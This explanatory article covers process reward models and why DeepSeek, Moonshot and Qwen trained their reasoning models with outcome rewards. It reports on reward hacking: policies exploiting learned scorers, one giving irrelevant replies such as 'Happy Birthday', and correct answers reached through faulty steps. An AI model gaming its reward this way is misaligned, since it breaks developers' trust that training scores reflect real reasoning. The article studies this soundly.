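# Why developers of reasoning models found process reward models hard to use in training

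## What is a process reward model?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores the individual steps of another model's reasoning. Developers build PRMs for reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The usual alternative is an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final answer. A PRM is like a maths teacher who marks every line of a student's working instead of just the final answer.

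Researchers have compared the two kinds of scoring since at least 2022, mostly on mathematics, and the early results for PRMs were good. In January 2025, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, described strong reasoning models that they had trained without using a PRM as a source of reward. The same month, the Qwen team at Alibaba released improved PRMs and described the difficulties it had met while building its own. These were mainly in labelling the training data and evaluating the finished models.

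### How a reward trains a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by trial and error. The usual name for the model in training is the policy, and one round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a question, for example a competition problem with a known answer.
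2. The policy samples several complete answers to it, reasoning included. Each of these is a rollout.
3. A scorer gives every rollout a number, the reward.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that rollouts with good rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

Training then repeats with new questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, reports that each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit later raised to 65,536, and training lasted 10,400 steps.

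The simplest scorer is an answer checker, a fixed rule or program that evaluates the final answer. For mathematics, DeepSeek's checker compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

Such a reward is easy to compute, but it gives only one number for thousands of tokens. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the reward does not show which reasoning step caused the success or failure. Working that out is called the credit assignment problem, and PRMs are one attempt to solve it.

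### The advantage, and a worked case

Reinforcement learning updates the policy using the advantage, which is how much better an action or answer did than expected. The raw reward is less useful because a score of 1 provides no new information on a question that the policy always gets right, but a lot on one that it nearly always fails. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a positive advantage makes the tokens in that action or answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

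What counts as "expected" depends on the method. DeepSeek's is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used again for R1. GRPO compares several answers to the same question with one another. For answer number i, with reward rᵢ, in a group of G answers:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) ÷ (standard deviation of r₁ … r_G)

Suppose the policy samples four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. If only one answer in sixteen were right, its advantage would be about 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

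GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If one of the failed answers runs to 3,000 tokens, and the first 2,700 are sound but a sign error ruins the rest, the update lowers the probability of all 3,000 tokens with the same advantage of −0.58. That includes the tokens of a correct setup that the policy should repeat.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalising wrong answers affects the probability of right ones. They sampled eight answers to each maths question and kept the questions with a mix of right and wrong answers. For each of these questions, they applied a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model. For many questions the update barely raised the probability of the right answers, and for some it lowered it. The smallest gains tended to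 come where the wrong answers were nearly correct. The probability of right answers generally rose much more without the penalties.

Penalizing every token in a wrong answer equally is crude, but it worked better than no penalty. A full training run without penalties ended 1.3% lower in average performance than ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues softened the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that did most to make right answers less likely. This improved results on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and didn't require a PRM.

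### What step scores would change

*DeepSeekMath* also sets out a version of GRPO for step scores. A PRM scores every step of every answer in the group. The program normalises each score by subtracting the mean of all these scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

Suppose the same four answers have three steps each, and the PRM gives each right step a 1 and each wrong step a 0, counting every step after a mistake as wrong. If six of the twelve marks are 1s, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so after normalization a right step gets +1 and a wrong step gets −1.

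| Answer | Steps 1, 2, 3 | Advantage from the outcome reward (all steps) | Advantages from step scores (steps 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, right, right | +1.73 | +3, +2, +1 |
| B | right, right, wrong | −0.58 | +1, 0, −1 |
| C | right, wrong, wrong | −0.58 | −1, −2, −1 |
| D | wrong, wrong, wrong | −0.58 | −3, −2, −1 |

Answer B shows why step scores are appealing. It gets the same outcome reward as answer D, which was wrong from the first line. With step scores, the update makes B's good opening more likely and its mistake less likely. This only partly solves the problem, though. The correct first step of answer C still gets a total of −1, because the sum includes the two bad steps that follow it.

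Step scores could also help on very hard questions. If all four answers fail, all four rewards equal the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a form of step-level supervision for GRPO, lists this among GRPO's main limitations. A good PRM could still distinguish an answer that goes wrong on its last line from one that goes wrong on its first.

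In 2024, DeepSeek tested step rewards on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO did better on two maths benchmarks with step rewards than with one reward per answer. Both versions used trained reward models, so the test did not compare a PRM with an answer checker. The answers were probably also short, since the paper's main training run capped them at 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero's starting limit was 32 times as high.

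### PRMs and value models

A PRM judges whether the current step is correct, while a value model estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer from a partial solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Qwen team, makes this distinction. The two are easy to confuse because both read unfinished reasoning and return a number, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes them as related.

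A PRM's score for a step can be higher or lower than a value model's. Suppose a policy writes 7 × 8 = 54 but nearly always rechecks its arithmetic a few lines later. A PRM should score the step low because it is wrong, while a value model should score it high because the final answer is still likely to be right. Now suppose the policy expands a large product correctly but then gets stuck in the resulting algebra. A PRM should score that step high, and a value model should score it low. Whether a step is correct does not depend on the policy that continues the solution, but the value model's forecast does, since a stronger policy recovers from more mistakes.

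In practice, PRMs and value models overlap. A common way to label a step for a PRM is to sample continuations from it and count how many succeed, which estimates the chance of success from that step, the same quantity a value model predicts.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, trains a value model alongside the policy and uses its predictions to compute an advantage for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that GRPO omits the value model because it is usually about as large as the policy, so training it uses more memory and computation, and because its task is hard when the only reward comes at the end. Long chains of thought make the task harder, since the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on.

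### Ranking answers and supplying the reward

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) sorts the uses of PRMs into two groups, those that improve a policy's answers at inference time and those that train the policy.

The standard way to use a PRM at inference time is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one that the scorer rates highest. A PRM returns one score per step, so developers have to choose how to combine the scores. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and multiplied the step scores. An answer with steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 then gets 0.73, and one with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2 gets 0.20, so a single doubtful step can give the whole answer a low score. Some developers also use a PRM earlier, to discard weak partial answers during a search.

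In training, the PRM's scores become the reward in step 3 of the loop. Scoring is much harder here than in best-of-N selection, where the policy does not respond to the scores and an error leads to at most one bad pick. During training, each update moves the policy toward whatever the PRM scores highly, even when the score is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that process rewards give denser feedback than outcome rewards but are harder to collect and easier to hack if badly specified. Evidence that a PRM ranks answers well is therefore weak evidence that it will work well in training, and the two founding studies differ on this point.

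### The early evidence

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with whole-number answers. They counted wrong final answers and also had people check solutions with correct final answers for faulty steps. One such solution reached the right number of face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

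They trained a PRM on about 9,900 human step labels from 1,560 solutions. They also trained an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Unlike an answer checker, an ORM never sees the reference answer when it scores. For every system in the table below, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and picked one by majority vote or with the help of the PRM or ORM.

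| Training | Picked by | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among solutions with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
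| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as imitating human solutions and needed far less labelling, but the solutions that reached correct answers contained many more faulty steps. Using either scorer considerably increased the number of correct answers and reduced the faulty steps behind them.

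The last two rows matter most here, because in them Uesato and colleagues trained a policy against a PRM. They used expert iteration. For each step, the policy proposed 96 candidates, and the program kept the one with the highest PRM score and continued from there. The policy then learned to imitate the finished solutions. This worked, but no better than the same method with an ORM. The figures for faulty steps are based on 200 solutions per system, and the paper's ranges for the two rows overlap almost entirely.

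The ORM and PRM may have tied partly because the ORM had learned to judge steps, much as a PRM does. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the ORM than computing the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. The comparison was also uneven, because the PRM started from the ORM's weights and was trained on little data of its own.

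*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), published a year later, did the most for the reputation of PRMs. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and trained their PRM on 800,000 step labels from human annotators. They tested it by best-of-N, with 1,860 sampled solutions per problem. The PRM's pick was correct on 78.2% of a representative subset of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed instead of training it against the PRM, so the result shows how well a PRM can choose among answers a policy already produces. It does not show what happens when the policy learns from the PRM's scores.

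## What did the developers report, and what evidence did they give?

Of the three developers, only DeepSeek reports that it tried and abandoned a PRM while developing a reasoning model. The Qwen team built PRMs but did not test them as a source of reward in training.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek's account takes up one paragraph in a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts". It concerns the early stages of the project and lists three limitations:

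1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from a model may not be good enough, and labelling by hand does not scale.
3. A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which means that the policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the scorer instead of reasoning better. Retraining the PRM takes more computing resources and complicates the training pipeline.

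In the same paragraph, DeepSeek grants that PRMs are good at reranking a policy's answers and helping to guide a search. It concludes that, in its experiments, these advantages were small compared with the computation a PRM added to large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also warns that its failures with PRMs and tree search do not show that these approaches cannot produce effective reasoning models. The word "inevitably" is therefore much stronger than the rest of the passage.

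DeepSeek published almost no evidence that would let a reader check the claim. *DeepSeek-R1* contains no table or training curve for the PRM trial, and it does not give the size of the PRM, the source of its step labels, the rule for splitting answers into steps, or the number of training steps before reward hacking began. To support the point about reward hacking, it cites a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues rather than DeepSeek's own results. *Stop Summation* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with PRMs, documents cases of reward hacking, including a policy that learned to give irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday."

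DeepSeek's PRM trial may also have failed for reasons unrelated to PRMs, if DeepSeek ran it on one of the small models from the initial phase of the project. Those models had 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve either one on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition that DeepSeek used as its main validation test, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek does not say which model it used for the PRM trial.

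The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks, whether a PRM or a trained outcome reward model. It explains that DeepSeek had observed such models to be susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them is costly and complicated. This explanation does not mention the difficulties of defining and labelling steps, and its objections apply to any learned scorer, including one that scores only final answers.

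### What DeepSeek rewarded instead

DeepSeek did not need a learned scorer because it chose questions it could mark with a fixed rule. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reasoning data consisted of 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

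DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed R1-Zero, was trained with a wider mix of rewards. R1-Zero had sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward scores the reasoning text by counting words, and it gives one number for the whole answer. For general requests such as writing tasks, DeepSeek used two trained reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and the safety model read the whole response, including the chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore used neural reward models and rewarded properties of the chain of thought, but it did not use a neural reward model to judge whether the reasoning was correct.

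DeepSeek also used a language model as a judge when the judge had a reference answer to compare with. It describes this method and fixed rules as robust ways to limit reward hacking, at least for questions with short, well-defined answers. It used DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, as the judge when selecting correct answers for a later round of fine-tuning.

The paper's only data on reward hacking come from the helpfulness model. DeepSeek built this model by having DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order, and keeping the pairs with a clear winner. This produced 66,000 pairs, none about reasoning questions. The model scored only the final summary, not the chain of thought. DeepSeek's figure shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, falls. DeepSeek used preference rewards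 only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, and notes that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking.

This is decent evidence that a policy can exploit a learned scorer in DeepSeek's setting, but weak evidence about PRMs. Helpfulness has no reference answer, and the scorer was not trained on reasoning questions or given any reasoning as input. A PRM for mathematics would have different flaws, which might be easier or harder to exploit.

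DeepSeek gave much better evidence that outcome rewards work. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a policy can clearly learn a great deal from one reward per answer. But DeepSeek published no matching run with a PRM, and the result therefore does not show whether step scores would have made training faster, slower or worse.

### Moonshot's results without a PRM

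In the Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model for text and images, Moonshot writes that strong performance is possible without process reward models (PRMs), value functions or Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many branching partial solutions. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME and 96.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 74.4% and 94.8% for OpenAI's o1. These scores show that a developer could match o1 on these tests without a PRM. They don't show that adding one would have been a mistake, and Moonshot reports no failed PRM trial.

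Moonshot argued for a simpler design with no separate search program. A search program builds a tree of partial solutions, has a critic model score each one, and extends the most promising. Moonshot pointed out that both the partial solutions and the critic's feedback can be text, so a single long chain of thought can contain the whole search. In it, the policy can make an attempt, remark that it is going wrong, and try a different one. Moonshot trained the policy to write this kind of text, with room for 128,000 tokens, so that a longer chain of thought serves as a longer search.

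If this works, the policy learns to check its own steps, and a separate checking model becomes less necessary. Moonshot observed that performance kept improving as it extended the context length, which fits the argument. But Moonshot was comparing shorter contexts with longer ones, so the result doesn't test whether a PRM would have helped.

*Kimi k1.5* also argues more directly against step-level credit, saying that penalising a mistake may keep the policy from learning to recover from one. Moonshot offers this as a hypothesis about value functions. The benefit it claims for leaving out the value model is more efficient training.

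The basic reward in k1.5 is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Moonshot checked answers to programming problems by running test cases. For questions with free-form answers, it trained a reward model to predict whether k1.5's answer matched the reference. DeepSeek's policy would seem to exclude using a neural reward model on a reasoning task like this, but the model's task is much narrower than a PRM's because it compares two answers and does not judge an argument.

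Moonshot later added a reward for length, because answers grew very long during training. For several answers to the same question, the program computes:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

The length reward scores the whole answer rather than its individual steps. A correct answer gets λ, and a wrong answer gets λ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. If four answers are 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens long, their λ values are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. The 4,000-token answer gains 0.25 if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong, while the longest answer loses 0.5 either way. The program multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the basic reward. Moonshot left the length reward out at the start of training because it could slow early progress.

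An outcome reward also reinforces correct answers that come from faulty reasoning, a weakness that Uesato and colleagues measured in 2022. Moonshot treated this as a form of reward hacking and tried to prevent it by removing multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. It then had a model guess the answer to each remaining general question without reasoning, and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was right. DeepSeek kept its 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, which have four to eight options each, so a random guess earns full reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

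Moonshot's filter takes little compute and needs no step labels, but it only deals with answers that are easy to guess. A policy can still reach a hard-to-guess answer through a bad argument, which is the kind of error a PRM is meant to catch.

### Qwen's faulty and repaired PRMs

The Qwen paper by Zhang and colleagues has far more data on PRMs than either of the others, but its subject is how to build a model that finds errors in mathematical reasoning. The team built its first PRMs in the usual way. When each of these picked one of eight answers, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was between 64.4% and 65.5%, below the 66.2% achieved by a simple majority vote.

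The team also used ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or indicate that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. A PRM trained on human step labels scored 56.5, while two trained on automatic labels scored 40.2, despite having more training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the automatic labelling method, Monte Carlo estimation, which counts successful continuations.

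One of the PRMs trained on automatic labels had beaten the PRM trained on human labels at picking answers, even though it was much worse at finding errors. This made the team doubt best-of-N as a test. Best-of-N counts only final answers, so a PRM gets full credit for choosing a solution with a correct answer and a faulty derivation. A PRM that rightly marks such a solution down can score lower.

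To see how often PRMs miss these cases, Zhang and colleagues tested seven open PRMs from other developers on the ProcessBench solutions that had correct answers but wrong steps. The PRMs' average rates of locating the error ranged from 9.7% to 27.8%. Four of them gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer, in more than 40% of responses, so they were behaving partly like outcome reward models. OpenAI's 2023 result also came from best-of-N, so it is weak evidence of how well PRMs find errors.

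To train its improved PRMs, the team kept only the examples where the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the error. The new 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and found the error in 53.9% of the cases where the final answer was correct despite an error in the steps. The 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 and found the error in 58.1% of those cases. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that the team prompted to act as a judge, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, so even then a specialised PRM was not the most accurate step checker available.

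Gains in choosing answers were smaller, as the average best-of-8 results over the seven benchmarks show:

| Picked by | Answers from a 7B policy | Answers from a 72B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| New 7B PRM | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| 72B outcome reward model | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| New 72B PRM | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Perfect choice (any of the eight is correct) | 74.7% | 77.5% |

The small PRM helped with the small policy, but with the large policy it did slightly worse than a majority vote. The large PRM and the outcome reward model of the same size scored almost the same in both columns. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small PRM's result with the large policy to the difficulty of supervising a policy ten times its size. This matters for training because the policy may improve while the PRM stays the same.

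The team did not run that experiment, and it lists the best way to use PRMs in reinforcement learning as unexplored in its limitations. The Qwen results are therefore good evidence that PRMs are hard to build and easy to overrate, but they include no evidence that a policy hacked a PRM or that training with one failed.

### The rewards behind Qwen's reasoning models

Qwen released its own reasoning models in the following months and trained them with an outcome reward. In its March 2025 announcement of QwQ-32B, Qwen wrote that instead of traditional reward models it had used an accuracy verifier for mathematics and a server that ran code against test cases. It then ran a short second stage of reinforcement learning for general abilities, using a general reward model and rule-based verifiers. The announcement doesn't mention PRMs. Qwen reported performance comparable to DeepSeek-R1, which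 has about twenty times as many parameters.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that for the reasoning stage, Qwen collected 3,995 questions, each with a verifier, and trained on them with GRPO. The largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps. This run was much shorter than R1-Zero's, but Qwen started from a model that had already been trained on examples of long reasoning.

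Qwen filtered those examples for their reasoning as well as their answers, removing solutions with a wrong answer, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork, or a summary that did not match the reasoning before it. This filter checks the process, but it runs only once, before reinforcement learning starts. The policy gets no reward for passing it, so it cannot learn to exploit it.

A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, and Qwen used three types of reward:

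- fixed rules, for example to check whether an answer followed instructions about format;
- a language model that scored the response against a reference answer;
- a reward model trained on human preferences, for requests with no reference answer.

Qwen says that well-designed rules judge correctness very precisely and prevent problems such as reward hacking. This is close to DeepSeek's reasoning, and Qwen also offers no experiment to support it. It is also a general reason to prefer rules. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not discuss PRMs in its description of post-training, so it is unclear whether Qwen tried its own PRMs as a reward and rejected them, or saw no need to try.

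For most of its smaller models, Qwen used another source of detailed feedback. The small model wrote an answer, and training moved its probabilities for each token toward those of a larger Qwen3 model. This provides feedback on every token without step labels, and Qwen reports that it took a tenth of the computing time of the full four-stage process. This method requires a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot replace a PRM for a developer training its best model.

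### Obstacles and evidence compared

The table lists DeepSeek's obstacles separately because the evidence for them differs.

| Developer | Obstacle named | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Steps are hard to define in general reasoning | None |
| DeepSeek | Automatic step labels may be poor, and human labels do not scale | None |
| DeepSeek | The policy hacks the PRM | A training curve for a helpfulness reward model, but none for a PRM |
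| DeepSeek | Running and retraining a PRM adds cost and complexity | A statement about its own experiments, without figures |
| Moonshot (*Kimi k1.5*) | None specific to PRMs; a hypothesis that value functions may discourage useful exploration | Results level with o1 without a PRM, but no comparison with one |
| Qwen, PRM research (Zhang and colleagues) | Monte Carlo labels are noisy, and best-of-N overrates PRMs | Comparisons of labelling methods and tests of many PRMs, but no reinforcement learning |
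| Qwen, reasoning models (Qwen; *Qwen3 Technical Report*) | None specific to PRMs; a remark that good rules prevent reward hacking | Strong results with outcome rewards, but no comparison with a PRM |

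## Where does one reasoning step end?

DeepSeek's first objection to PRMs was that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no example of the difficulty. To score steps, a developer has to choose a rule for dividing the text into them, and no simple rule suits every kind of text. The rule determines how much reasoning each label covers and how many scores an answer gets.

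### Common ways to cut

Lightman and colleagues avoided much of the problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's study of PRMs, by training their model to write one step per line. In one example, the task is to find a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator, x. The model writes the denominator as 3x − 7 on one line, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5 on the next, and reaches 5x = 6x − 14 two lines later. Each line holds one small claim that a person can check. In its tree-search experiments, DeepSeek similarly prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags.

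More commonly, developers cut text that the model has laid out in its own way. Zhang and colleagues split the solutions in Qwen's training data at blank lines. *ConfSpec* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models faster, uses the same rule for long chains of thought. Other developers cut after a fixed number of tokens. All of these rules are cheap to apply, and all of them can go wrong:

| Cut | Algebra | Code | Prose |
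|---|---|---|---|
| Every line break | Two operations on one line share a label | A line such as "else:" contains nothing to judge | A whole paragraph becomes one step |
| Every blank line | A displayed equation can split one sentence into three steps | A long function can become one step | A claim and the doubt that follows it can share a label |
| Fixed number of tokens | The cut can turn 5x = 6x − 14 into 5x = 6x | A step can stop halfway through an expression | A step can stop just before the word "not" |

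Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, used low-confidence tokens to locate the points where a model makes decisions, and found that line breaks match these points poorly. Only 2.7% of a maths model's lowest-confidence tokens were line breaks. In code, 80% of the low-confidence tokens were in comments, although comments made up only 19% of the text. Most of those comments planned the lines that followed. A PRM that scores each line of code may therefore mostly score lines that carry out decisions the model has already made.

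### The cut changes the score

Lightman and colleagues, like the Qwen team, multiplied the step scores to get a score for the whole answer. The product is meant to be the probability that every step is correct. If every step scores 0.95, a derivation split into three steps gets 0.95³, or 0.857, while the same text split into six gets 0.95⁶, or 0.735.

If the scores were perfect probabilities, splitting steps would not change their product. Three steps that each have a 0.95 chance of being right multiply to about 0.857. If each is split in half, the six halves should score about 0.975 each, which gives roughly the same product. But a PRM that learned its scores on steps of one size won't necessarily raise them when the steps get smaller. The policy can then gain reward during training by changing how many steps it writes.

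Two common alternatives to the product are the lowest step score and the last step score. The lowest score stays at 0.95 in this example however many steps the solution is cut into, but in general more steps mean more chances for a stray low score. The last score depends least on the number of steps but ignores all the earlier scores.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three rules by best-of-8, using answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy. These are some of their averages over seven benchmarks, on which a majority vote scored 66.2%:

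| PRM | Source of step labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Qwen 72B | Monte Carlo, filtered by an LLM judge | 68.5% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| New Qwen 7B | Monte Carlo, filtered by an LLM judge | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 7B trained on OpenAI's data | Human | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 7B trained on Math-Shepherd, an open dataset | Monte Carlo | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
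| Math-Shepherd's own 7B PRM | Monte Carlo | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

The rule for turning step scores into a single score matters about as much as the PRM itself. The new 7B model scores 1.4 points above majority voting when the step scores are multiplied together, but 0.1 points below it when only the last step's score is used.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last step's score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. Such a PRM predicts at each step whether the final answer will be right. Each prediction already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying them counts the same evidence repeatedly. The fourth row fits this advice but the fifth does not. They also concede that using only the last score departs from the purpose of a PRM.

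Two other experiments changed where steps were cut but kept the PRM the same. Liu and colleagues had two existing PRMs score at five random positions instead of at line breaks, as they normally do. Best-of-64 accuracy fell from 86.5% to 86.2% with one and from 88.7% to 87.7% with the other. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four PRMs on long answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The answers were cut either at blank lines or at words that signal reflection, and no PRM's result changed by more than one problem.

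These small effects suggest that poorly placed step boundaries often do little harm when a PRM is used only to pick an answer. But Liu and colleagues scored each answer by its lowest step score, and Yang and colleagues by its last, so neither experiment tested the product of the step scores, which depends most on the number of steps. Neither experiment covered training, where the boundaries determine which tokens get credit.

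### Long chains and the first-error convention

Long chains of thought add to these problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition problems from 2024, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote 711 tokens of output. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to write long reasoning in larger, self-contained steps, and its answers to AIME problems still averaged 25.8 steps. If each step scores 0.95, the product of the scores for a 26-step answer is only 0.26.

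The content of these chains causes more difficulty than their length. The model may guess a value, try it, find a contradiction and start again. "Perhaps n is 12" is not a mistake if the model then tests it, and a wrong calculation does little harm if the model corrects it two paragraphs later. Agents that take separate actions have more natural boundaries between steps than a chain of thought does.

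The usual way of labelling steps does not allow for a model making a mistake and then trying again. Lightman and colleagues had people label each solution only up to its first wrong step. They did this partly to keep the comparison with outcome rewards simple, since both methods show that a wrong solution contains a mistake and step labels add only its location. It also reduced the work of labelling, because an annotator could stop at the first error. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first wrong one, reasoning that later steps no longer matter after an error. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several benchmarks that only test whether a model can find the first error.

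Labeling steps only up to the first error works for short solutions, in which a model rarely notices its own mistakes. But suppose a model writes a long chain of twelve steps, makes a wrong substitution in the third, notices it in the fifth, and solves the problem correctly in the rest. This convention keeps three labels (right, right, wrong) and discards the other nine steps. A PRM trained this way gets no examples of a correct step that follows a wrong one.

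Yang and colleagues tested the effect on three existing PRMs. They collected solutions with correct final answers and divided them into two sets, one with no wrong steps and one in which the model had made a mistake and corrected it. They then measured how often each PRM accepted the solution as correct:

| PRM | No wrong steps | Mistake made and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork 7B | 93% | 59% |
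| Math-Shepherd 7B | 79% | 27% |

Some of this drop may come from how the PRMs' step scores are combined. A low score for a wrong step is correct, even if the model fixes the mistake later. But when a solution's overall score is the minimum or product of its step scores, one fixed mistake can give an otherwise good solution a low score.

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had annotators look for every error in a reasoning chain, not just the first. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 chains, averaging 4,418 tokens, from three reasoning models, including R1, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Splitting the chains at blank lines produced too many tiny steps for people to label, so the team had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one subtask, with an average of 16 per chain.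 Annotators with postgraduate degrees then marked whether each section was correct, whether it was useful and whether it contained reflection. They judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and about 68% of the reflections useless.

Each model had to find the wrong sections. The F1 score combines the share of wrong sections that a model flagged with the share of its flags that were correct, and 100 is perfect. Qwen's 7B PRM scored 29.2 and its 72B PRM 26.4, while four other PRMs scored 12.0 or less. The best LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 19.9, though it had scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, where the task was to find the first error in shorter solutions. The two benchmarks use different measures, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

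The PRMs' results on DeltaBench depend partly on a somewhat arbitrary threshold. The benchmark treated a PRM as having marked a section wrong if the PRM scored it more than one standard deviation below the average. The PRMs did better on a simpler test without a threshold: the section to which Qwen's 7B PRM gave its lowest score was wrong in 49% of chains. Length alone doesn't explain the poor results either, since the PRMs did about equally badly on shorter and longer chains. A more likely cause is that developers had trained them on small steps from tidy solutions, while DeltaBench's sections were large and full of retries.

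### Labelling what comes after a mistake

Yang and colleagues replaced the first-error convention with two rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as right. Under these rules, step four of the twelve-step example would be wrong and steps five to twelve would be right. To get sensible boundaries, the team removed all line breaks from about 2,000 long solutions, had a language model split them into steps by meaning, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write in that format. An LLM judge then labelled the steps in that model's solutions.

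The resulting PRM scored an F1 of 0.83 on individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best of the others. It also did best on the AIME answers with the simple cuts, picking a right answer for 15 or 16 of the 30 problems, while the next-best PRM did so for 10 or 11. Those answers came from a different model, so the advantage did not depend on the new format.

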